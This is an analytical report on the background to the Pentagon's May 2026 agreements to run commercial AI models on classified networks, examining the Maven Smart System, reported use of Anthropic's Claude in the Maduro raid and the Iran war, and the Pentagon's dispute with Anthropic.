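# The Iran War and the Venezuela Raid as Background to the Pentagon's May 2026 AI Agreements

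## The May 2026 agreements and the operations reporters linked to them

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of American technology companies to run their AI systems on its classified networks. Four months earlier, American forces had raided Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and nine weeks earlier the United States and Israel had begun striking Iran. By the time of the announcement, American media had reported, largely from unnamed sources, that the military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in both operations. Some journalists therefore treated the raid or the war as background to the agreements. Whether either one helps to explain the agreements depends partly on what AI did in each operation.

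### What the Pentagon announced

The release on the website of the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that the morning version of the release left out Oracle and that the Pentagon's technology office added it in a post on X a few hours later. Many news reports name only seven companies because they were written from the morning version, and ABC News was still counting seven on 4 May.

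The eight companies were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract while others were finalising details. OpenAI said its part was an agreement it had made public about two months earlier, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and AP could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. The Pentagon gave no prices and no date for when the models would be available. The announcement therefore included a good deal of existing work and did not mean that eight new systems went live on 1 May.

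The release describes the systems' purposes in general terms. The companies' systems will "streamline data synthesis", improve "situational understanding" and "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", across warfighting, intelligence and the department's internal business. The Pentagon will put them to "lawful operational use", a phrase that recalls its long argument with Anthropic over whether a supplier may set limits on use beyond those in law. Anthropic is not on the list, although its Claude had been the only such model on classified networks.

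That wording covers very different activities. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasized paperwork such as briefing papers, rigid forms and talking points. AFP's *Pentagon signs classified AI deals with tech giants, snubs Anthropic* (2026) attributed "mission planning, weapons targeting and other purposes" to a statement, but the posted release mentions neither planning nor targeting. Both readings are plausible because a clerk and a targeting officer could use the same access.

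The networks are named for the Pentagon's "Impact Levels", which sort cloud computing systems by how sensitive the data on them may be. Impact Level 6 handles data up to secret. DefenseScoop describes Impact Level 7 as the most stringent category, for top secret and other highly sensitive material, while Breaking Defense calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, puts both levels at secret. The two defence publications are probably more accurate, since they agree and cover the Pentagon daily.

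### What it means to put a language model on a classified network

Most of the products at issue are large language models. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude, and Grok all work this way. Grok comes from Elon Musk's xAI, which the New York Times listed where the release has SpaceX. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses the wider term "foundation model" because many of these systems also handle images and sound. A user can give one several reports and ask for a summary, or ask which reports contradict each other. Training and checking matter because the answer will be fluent even when it is wrong.

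In Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Gregory Allen, who formerly directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told ABC News that around 2019 an analyst could feed drone imagery to a model and learn that a photo showed 20 people. A current system, he said, can add that none of the 20 were there the day before, that they are standing by a vehicle with a certain range, and that they have weapons nearby. In effect, it writes a first draft of the intelligence report for a person to review. Allen also described systems that identify which aircraft or artillery are within range and recommend one for the strike. He was describing what the technology can do and did not say that it had been used this way in Iran or Venezuela.

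An ordinary chatbot runs in its maker's data centres and users reach it over the internet, so nobody may paste a secret document into it. To use the same model on secret material, the Pentagon needs a copy on computers that are cleared for that material and separated from the public internet. One company supplies the model and usually another supplies the cloud it runs on, and the list of eight includes both kinds. The New York Times, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, judged the deals with cloud hosts less significant than those with OpenAI and Google, because the terms agreed with model makers will determine how the Pentagon uses AI in war.

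How much a company can see of its models' use after supplying them depends on the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden kinds of use. It also rules out putting the models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, where they might steer a weapon. NVIDIA and Reflection, by contrast, would supply open-source models, a source told AFP, and a customer can run these without the vendor's continuing access. That frees the Pentagon from dependence on the vendor, and presumably also leaves the vendor with little means of checking what the Pentagon does with the models.

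Intelligence agencies protect secrets by giving each analyst only what that analyst needs to know. Fortune (2026) pointed out in April that an AI assistant that has learned all of an agency's secrets could reveal them to anyone who asks. This risk grows when the agency connects a model to many stores of documents or trains it on them. Running a model on a classified network does not by itself create the risk, because the model initially contains no secret information.

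### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon already had a large AI deployment, GenAI.mil, which it launched in December 2025 to offer commercial AI models to service members and civilian staff. The platform runs at Impact Level 5, which allows sensitive but unclassified information. The release says that in five months more than 1.3 million people used it, entered tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. These figures measure activity rather than results. The release also says that users cut many tasks "from months to days", but does not name any of them.

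Some reports conflated the GenAI.mil platform with the new agreements. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) said the new tools would come through the platform, whereas the release cites the platform as proof of what AI is already doing and says the new capabilities will be for Levels 6 and 7. The distinction matters for the operations because a tool confined to unclassified data could do little to help plan a secret raid.

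Both efforts moved more slowly than the May language implied. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In September, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

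### From the raid to the announcement

The main dates in 2026 run as follows.

- 3 January: American forces raid Venezuela and capture Maduro. The next week the Pentagon starts a programme to try out leading AI models in combat, intelligence and management, and requires AI companies to renegotiate their contracts, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.
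- 15 February: Axios reports, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that the quarrel over Claude has reached the point of a threatened break.
- 27 February: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posts that the company has a deal for classified work. AP dates the deal to early March, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* places the post less than a day before President Trump announced strikes on Iran.
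- 28 February: The United States and Israel begin the strikes.
- March: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars its products from Pentagon work.
- 7 April: Trump orders a two-week ceasefire with Iran and later extends it.
- 27 April: Google signs its agreement for classified work, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).
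- 1 May: The Pentagon announces the agreements. On the same day Trump writes to Congress that hostilities with Iran "have terminated".

That letter had a legal purpose, because the War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to get Congress's approval for a war, and the 60 days ran out on 1 May. According to Axios's *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026), Trump wrote that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April. He also called Iran's threat to the United States "significant", according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, noted that he did not promise a withdrawal. American forces stayed in the region and a naval blockade continued. A letter to Trump on the website of Senator Kaine's office argued that the blockade itself counted as hostilities, and that both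 sides had kept using lethal force despite the ceasefire. On 7 May the United States struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas, but an American official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026). The agreements came during this shaky ceasefire, three weeks after the main bombing had stopped.

### How the press connected them

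Most reports on the announcement mention neither operation. These include the stories by AP, AFP, DW, Breaking Defense and Washington Technology. They also include the Washington Post's report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026), Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* for CNN, and Noury's *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) for Military Times. All of them present the dispute with Anthropic as the background. A longer version of the AP story, *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026), refers instead to Israel's war in Gaza and Lebanon, where American technology companies had helped Israel track targets and civilian deaths soared.

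When reporters did mention Iran, it was in connection with targeting. The New York Times listed drawing up target lists in a conflict "such as in Iran" as one potential use of the new tools, and later said that the Pentagon had not explained precisely how AI had helped to find targets there. The Times did not say in either passage that the war led to the agreements. Days before the announcement, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that the Google agreement came at a time when military AI "comes under scrutiny amid the Iran war". ABC News went furthest in linking the agreements to the war. Its 4 May article mentioned them alongside the Army's dispatch of nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the war began and a 30 April Senate hearing, where Senator Kirsten Gillibrand raised reports of strikes on schools and told Defense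 Secretary Pete Hegseth that he had yet to rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions.

None of these articles names Venezuela. DefenseScoop comes closest, mentioning disagreements over how the military was applying Claude "in certain operations". Earlier coverage had discussed the two operations together. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* (2026), published by Euronews on 6 March, eight weeks before the agreements with replacement suppliers, said that reports of Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran were raising new questions about the speed of military adoption. It presented those reports as part of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

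### Three things "context" can mean

Calling the operations the context of the agreements may mean only that they happened shortly before, which the dates confirm. But the Pentagon had also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, and GenAI.mil opened a few weeks before the raid. Timing alone does not explain why the raid should count as context when these earlier events do not.

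A reporter may mean instead that the operations raised the concerns surrounding the agreements. There is decent evidence of this for Iran, since Gillibrand, the day before the announcement, linked the question of AI and targeting to strikes in that war. But some of the concerns had other sources. AP traced them to Gaza and Lebanon. Anthropic's two sticking points were fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and its spokesperson told Axios in February that neither related to current operations.

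The strongest reading is that the Pentagon would not have made these agreements, or not so soon, without the raid or the war. The best testimony for this concerns the Venezuela raid, which the May reports left out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who acts as the Pentagon's technology chief, said on a podcast that an inquiry from Anthropic after the raid had alarmed the Pentagon's leaders about depending on one supplier, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. By 19 February, talks to bring rival models onto classified systems had become "more urgent", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On 1 May, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Michael was a party to the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to blame the company. Even on his account, the trigger was Anthropic's question about the raid,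 not how well AI performed in it.

The case for a causal link to the Iran war starts out weaker. OpenAI's deal became public before the first strikes did, so the fighting cannot have caused it, though preparations for war might have added pressure. Google signed two months into the war, so the war could more plausibly have influenced its deal, but the Pentagon's release mentions neither Iran nor Venezuela. In the release, the department attributes the agreements to its AI Acceleration Strategy and its wish to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Kahn thought the expansion "inevitable" and "long overdue". If that is right, the operations could have affected when it happened or on what terms, but probably not whether it happened.

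## The Maven Smart System and what a language model adds to it

Most accounts of Claude in military operations describe it as working inside the Maven Smart System, software built by the American data-analysis company Palantir. The Pentagon uses Maven as its main tool for intelligence and targeting. The military was finding targets with Maven before anyone added Claude, so a report that Maven helped choose a target does not establish that Claude did.

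Claude's connection to Maven is also firmer for Iran than for Venezuela. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says press reports link Claude to Maven in the Iran war, but only to "an unspecified Palantir system" in the capture of Maduro.

### Project Maven, Google and Palantir

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, signed the founding memo and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge of the daily work. The project would use computer vision, AI that recognises objects in images, to find people and vehicles in the footage. Cukor also wanted the results to go straight to the people running operations, Katrina Manson said in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the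 Age of AI Warfare* (2026), an interview for Tech Policy Press. Manson is a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026. Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but she concluded from her reporting that it was intended for targeting.

Cukor first hoped Google would provide both the recognition models and a digital map to display their results. Google employees protested against working on war, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then asked Palantir to build the map. He had known the company since 2009, and some people accused him of favouring it, which he disputes. According to Manson, Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. But it developed a pilot over six months in competition with other companies.

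Palantir has always been one of several contractors on Maven. Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that took part, in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "Maven" can therefore mean either the whole programme, including recognition models from many suppliers, or the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see those models' results. In news reports about Iran, it usually means the platform.

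The early versions worked badly. In Somalia, where the project first fielded its models, the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered. It also marked so many objects that the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again with help from a specialist, and eventually a model spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. That test did not go especially well either, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. The corps improved it through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which company engineers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software every 90 days.

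Maven's first publicly acknowledged use in specific strikes was in February 2024, when American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of CENTCOM, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. Claude was not involved, since Palantir and Anthropic did not announce their partnership for classified networks until nine months later.

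### One target, step by step

CSIS pieced together how the platform works from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and Manson's book. Suppose the target is a missile launcher parked near a road.

1. The software combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map, with information on friendly forces and civilian populations. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
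2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, including the launcher.
3. An analyst checks the box and confirms or rejects the label. Staff also decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how it ranks against other targets.
4. A user selects the launcher. The software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
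5. The user chooses a weapon, the chain of command approves the request, and a person orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or other sensors observe the result, and analysts store their assessment of the damage in the system.

The legal check in step 3 comes from Probasco's description of the exercises. CSIS's account of the demonstrations goes directly from selecting a target to choosing a weapon, so it is hard to tell how much, if at all, the software helps with the legal judgment.

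Much of the time saved has little to do with AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Cukor estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Ordinary software that put everything on one screen would have removed much of this manual work, even without image recognition.

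The platform is a decision-support system because a person still decides to strike, but people do less of the work leading up to that decision. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the developers' diagram of the decision cycle had a human at six points. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing the human at three of them, and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. Military leaders often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but the Pentagon's written policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson takes to mean something closer to supervision.

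### Where Claude fits

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Commercial customers can pick from a catalogue of models, but few models run on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. When CSIS published its explainer, it reported that Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to that point. A user types a question into a Palantir window and Claude writes the answer, but the map, the yellow boxes and the ranking of weapons do not depend on Claude.

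The evidence that Claude was in Maven is strong. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March 2026 that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic". Manson (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that Maven had integrated Claude and that American forces were using the system widely against Iran. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven, and described the American version as "powered in part" by Claude. There is much less evidence about which of Claude's functions troops used, and how often.

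Since the language model is one component, the Pentagon can in principle replace it, and Palantir says its software works with many models. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily". This helps explain why the Pentagon was still preparing in September to finish moving its classified work off Claude.

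### What the language model adds

The most concrete evidence is Palantir's own unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed. It describes four tools that use language models:

- Maven Threads lets users upload documents and analyse them.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build new functions without writing code.
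- Machine-Assisted Disclosure includes a library of policies to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

These descriptions show what Palantir offered, but not how well it worked. They mostly cover reading, searching and paperwork, much like what office workers do with a chatbot. None of them mentions choosing targets, although the same documentation lists generative AI beside target management and AI-enabled planning among the platform's basic capabilities. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). If so, the military is using the text functions heavily, but the figure doesn't show what people do with the output.

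In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield in plain language, receives several possible courses of action, and then uses the same window to carry out parts of a plan. CSIS describes the scenario as a notional illustration of features that Palantir was planning. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 shows a more developed version in which an assistant receives detections from drone sensors and suggests what to do next. Both demonstrations are marketing material, and Palantir chose the examples.

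Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, similarly told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. For example, computer vision might mark trucks in hundreds of separate images, and a language model given the whole list might report that they gather at the same depot every night. Because Batir worked on Maven and spoke under his own name, this is probably the best public evidence that language models do more in the system than summarise documents. However, he described what the models can do and did not say that anyone had used these abilities in a particular strike.

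*A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting* (O'Donnell, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review on 12 March, gives the account closest to target selection. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt of the article, an unnamed defence official said staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritise them, taking into account where aircraft are. People would then vet the recommendations. The official gave this as an example of how it might work and would neither confirm nor deny that the military was already doing it.

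The Washington Post's reporting on Iran is less tentative. According to The Decoder's summary, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That system was Maven with Claude embedded in it, and the older software already helped users find and sort targets, so the Post's account could be accurate even if Claude didn't do the ranking. Which component ranked the targets matters because the ranking determines what the military strikes first, and a language model can give a persuasive reason for a bad ranking.

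### What the productivity figures measure

The best-known evidence for Maven's value is Probasco's comparison from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the American campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

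Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. The study was about how the corps and its contractors developed the software, and Probasco thought it inappropriate to publish details of how it was used. The study does not explain how the corps measured performance. CSIS dates the result to the 2023–2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

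The comparison also involves different kinds of work. The Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the older cell was working in a real war. Satellites, networks and computers also improved during the two decades between them. The hundredfold cut in staff is still impressive, but AI probably accounts for only part of it. Claude did not contribute to it, because the interviews ended before Claude was available on classified networks.

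There is much less evidence about what language models add. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In GZERO Media (2026), Manson described the change as a rise from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. The official's agency ran part of Maven and had an interest in its success, and no published test supports the fivefold figure.

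The figure of 5,000 targets a day is best read as a capacity. Stanley said in September that American forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day. Even on the opening day, when they struck more than 1,000 targets, they used only about a fifth of the supposed capacity. Something other than that capacity must have limited the number of strikes, perhaps aircraft and munitions, or perhaps the time people needed to approve them. In that case, a faster language model would not have produced many more strikes, though it might have changed which targets people considered.

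These figures all measure speed or staffing, not how many targets the analysts identified correctly or how many civilians were nearby. Probasco found that soldiers noticed when changing weather made a recognition model worse, and that operators sometimes switched off models whose accuracy had dropped. This is reassuring about the operators, but it also confirms that the models' reliability varied with conditions. Even accurate recognition would not be enough, because a model can label a truck correctly without identifying who is in it.

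CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since people validate the AI's labels. That depends on whether they have time to check the labels properly. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check was eroding as the process sped up, and Defense One (2026) warned in March that faster deployment could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. Neither CSIS nor the critics cite measured error rates with and without the system, which would be needed to settle the disagreement.

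Such measurements may be impossible for past strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in the American strikes of February 2024. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described. Airwars therefore could not establish that AI contributed to the death. If CENTCOM cannot tell which of its strikes used AI, it also cannot calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

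### From 20,000 users to more than 100,000

Maven spread quickly despite these gaps. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that it had about 50,000 in January. He connected the increase since then with the Iran campaign, which the US calls Epic Fury: "Then [Operation] Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000."

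The user numbers do not clearly support that explanation. The number of users multiplied by two and a half in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. Palantir had claimed that the number of users was doubling every six months for more than two years, and the January figure fits that rate almost exactly. The war may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed as the user base got larger, but the number of users was already growing quickly before the first strikes.

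Many of the new users have no role in choosing targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer, according to Terrill, and the Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application. In October the Corps announced a licence covering all its commands, including the reserves. NATO members already use Maven, and Poland has signed a $300 million deal with Palantir, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026).

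Training had trouble keeping up with Maven's rollout. The Army instructed its Maven trainers from 23 to 27 February 2026, finishing the day before the war began. The head of the training plan said in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, an article on the Army's website, that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that training had to follow as quickly as possible.

### The decision to make Maven permanent

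On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, so it no longer depends on temporary funding. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and put the Army in charge of the contracts. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. If the Pentagon does this testing, it could produce some of the accuracy data that is now missing.

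The war probably did not cause the decision. The Pentagon had signed a $480 million contract with Palantir in May 2024 and, a year later, raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight said these increases had led her to expect the decision. Manson told the same publication that the decision formalised "things that were already happening".

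Probasco had doubts about making Maven a program of record, because it had grown so fast with "very little structure" and a formal program might stifle it. She thought the main benefit was to push the armed services to organise training and maintenance. A former senior defence official was more worried about what the platform might become. The official said that as a program of record it could in theory move from proposing targets for people to review to "doing targeting off of it". If Palantir also made it the central platform for all military command, the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade.

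The transition was unsettled in August. The Pentagon had appointed an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, to direct the program and had asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted an official who said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". People familiar with the work said the department had disclosed little about progress beyond scattered deployments. In late September, Harper reported Feinberg's deadline but did not say whether the Pentagon would meet it.

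The order also made replacing Claude more urgent. In the same month, the Pentagon committed to Maven for the long term and barred the company whose model powered Maven's language functions. To keep those functions, it needed at least one replacement that could run on classified networks. The May agreements brought in several candidates, but CSIS found it unclear which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would be available in Maven.

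## The raid that seized Nicolás Maduro and the reports that Claude was used

Early on 3 January 2026, more than 200 American special operations troops entered Caracas to seize Nicolás Maduro, while other American forces bombed several sites in and around the city. The Pentagon named the raid Operation Absolute Resolve. Almost six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Their sources were anonymous, and neither outlet could say what Claude had done.

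### The operation and its dead

Before the raid, overhead surveillance and people on the ground helped American agencies build a "pattern of life", a record of Maduro's habits and movements, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*. CSIS used satellite images and later accounts to estimate the damage at four sites, including the Fort Tiuna military complex and La Carlota air base.

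FBI personnel accompanied the troops to make the arrest. President Trump said that Maduro reached the thick door of a safe place but could not close it. By 4:29 a.m. Caracas time, helicopters had taken Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to the USS Iwo Jima, a warship in the Caribbean, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the ship carried them towards the United States to face narco-terrorism charges in New York. Maduro pleaded not guilty there a few days later.

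The death tolls come from the Venezuelan and Cuban governments. Cuba announced the day after the raid that 32 of its military and police officers had died. OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026) reported that by 6 January Venezuelan officials had counted at least 24 of their security officers dead, and that the attorney general, Tarek William Saab, spoke of "dozens" of dead officials and civilians. Venezuela's defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, later put the total at 83 dead and more than 112 wounded. EurAsian Times' *Blown To “Little Pieces* (2026) reported that the dead included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and the 32 Cubans. The other four may have been civilians.

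No Americans died. An administration official said seven service members were injured, according to Fox News' *Venezuelans flee to Colombia after Maduro's arrest* (2026). None of these figures separates deaths in the bombing from deaths in the ground fighting.

The raid took place on 3 January, according to *Hegseth Touts Deterrent Effect of Venezuela Raid During First 2026 Cabinet Meeting* (Lopez, 2026), an article from the Pentagon's news service. Some later accounts mistakenly place it in February, probably because the reports about Claude appeared on 13 February.

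### What the Journal, Axios and the Post reported

The Wall Street Journal, citing "people familiar with the matter," reported that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation to capture Maduro, according to the text republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). The Journal did not say what task Claude was used for, or whether the military used it in preparing the raid, carrying it out, or both. It acknowledged that it was not clear exactly how the military had used Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. The Journal also said that the military might have used other AI tools for unclassified work. The Pentagon declined to comment.

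Reuters relayed the Journal's account the same evening in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (Méndez and Babu, 2026), but wrote that it "could not immediately verify" it. The Reuters story, which many outlets carried, is therefore not a second source. The lack of verification does not count against the claim, since Reuters had only had a few hours to check it.

Two people "with knowledge of the situation" told Axios that the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in preparing for it, according to *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). This is the most specific published claim about timing, but it is still vague because an active operation involves many people far from the fighting. While the helicopters were in the air, staff elsewhere were presumably reading incoming reports and tracking forces.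 A language model could have helped them without having anything to do with a weapon.

Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role or say whether the military had used other companies' models. At first it was unsure whether Palantir was involved. Two days later, Axios wrote that the military had used Claude through the Palantir partnership, but did not explain how it knew. It may have found out independently or accepted the Journal's account.

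In March, The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, a long report on the Iran war, said in one sentence that the military had also used Claude to counter terror plots and in the raid on Maduro. The next sentence cites two people as saying that Iran was the first major war in which the military had used Claude. They may have been the sources for the raid too, but the wording is unclear. The article's main claims came from three people familiar with Maven, according to the reprint in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The sentence on the raid does not mention Maven or specify what Claude was used for or at which stage of the operation.

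At least two people told reporters that the military had used Claude. There may have been seven or more, but the same people could have spoken to more than one outlet. The timing of the reports also calls for some caution, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over contract terms in February, and people on either side could have gained from showing how much the military relied on Claude. This might explain why the sources talked to reporters when they did, but it doesn't suggest that they invented the story.

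### What the court records add

Better evidence came from Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote a memo on 2 March to justify the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" at a time of active military operations. He said in a later declaration that he meant a comment by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The complaint would make little sense unless the Pentagon believed it had used Claude in the raid.

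Neither the California order's account of the complaint nor the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled on a related case on 25 September, named the operation. The appeals court wrote of a "sensitive overseas military operation" and later said it may have been a "kinetic operation" to capture a foreign head of state. Anthropic had suggested this and had also given the court press reports about Maduro's capture, according to Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*. But Michael had talked openly on a podcast about an inquiry from Anthropic after the raid. Together, the memo, the podcast and the press reports make it very likely that the operation was the Maduro raid and that the military used Claude in some way.

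The September ruling supports the general point that the military used Claude through contractors. It can't confirm what Claude did in Caracas, because the judges did not name the operation and Claude's task in it remains undisclosed. Martinez cites a post on X by David Alandete, a White House correspondent, who went further and said the ruling confirmed that Claude was part of the technology the Pentagon used through Palantir.

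### What Claude may have done

Claude's other government work suggests how it might have been used in the raid. Axios reported that the military had previously used it to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. Martinez describes court documents that mention using it to process classified documents, summarise threat assessments and translate intercepted material. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that national security customers use Claude for modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

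Any of these uses could have been part of the raid, though some would have mattered far more than others. Claude might have translated a guard's phone call that revealed where Maduro was sleeping, or shortened a background report that no commander read. In either case, reporters could truthfully write that the military had used Claude in the operation.

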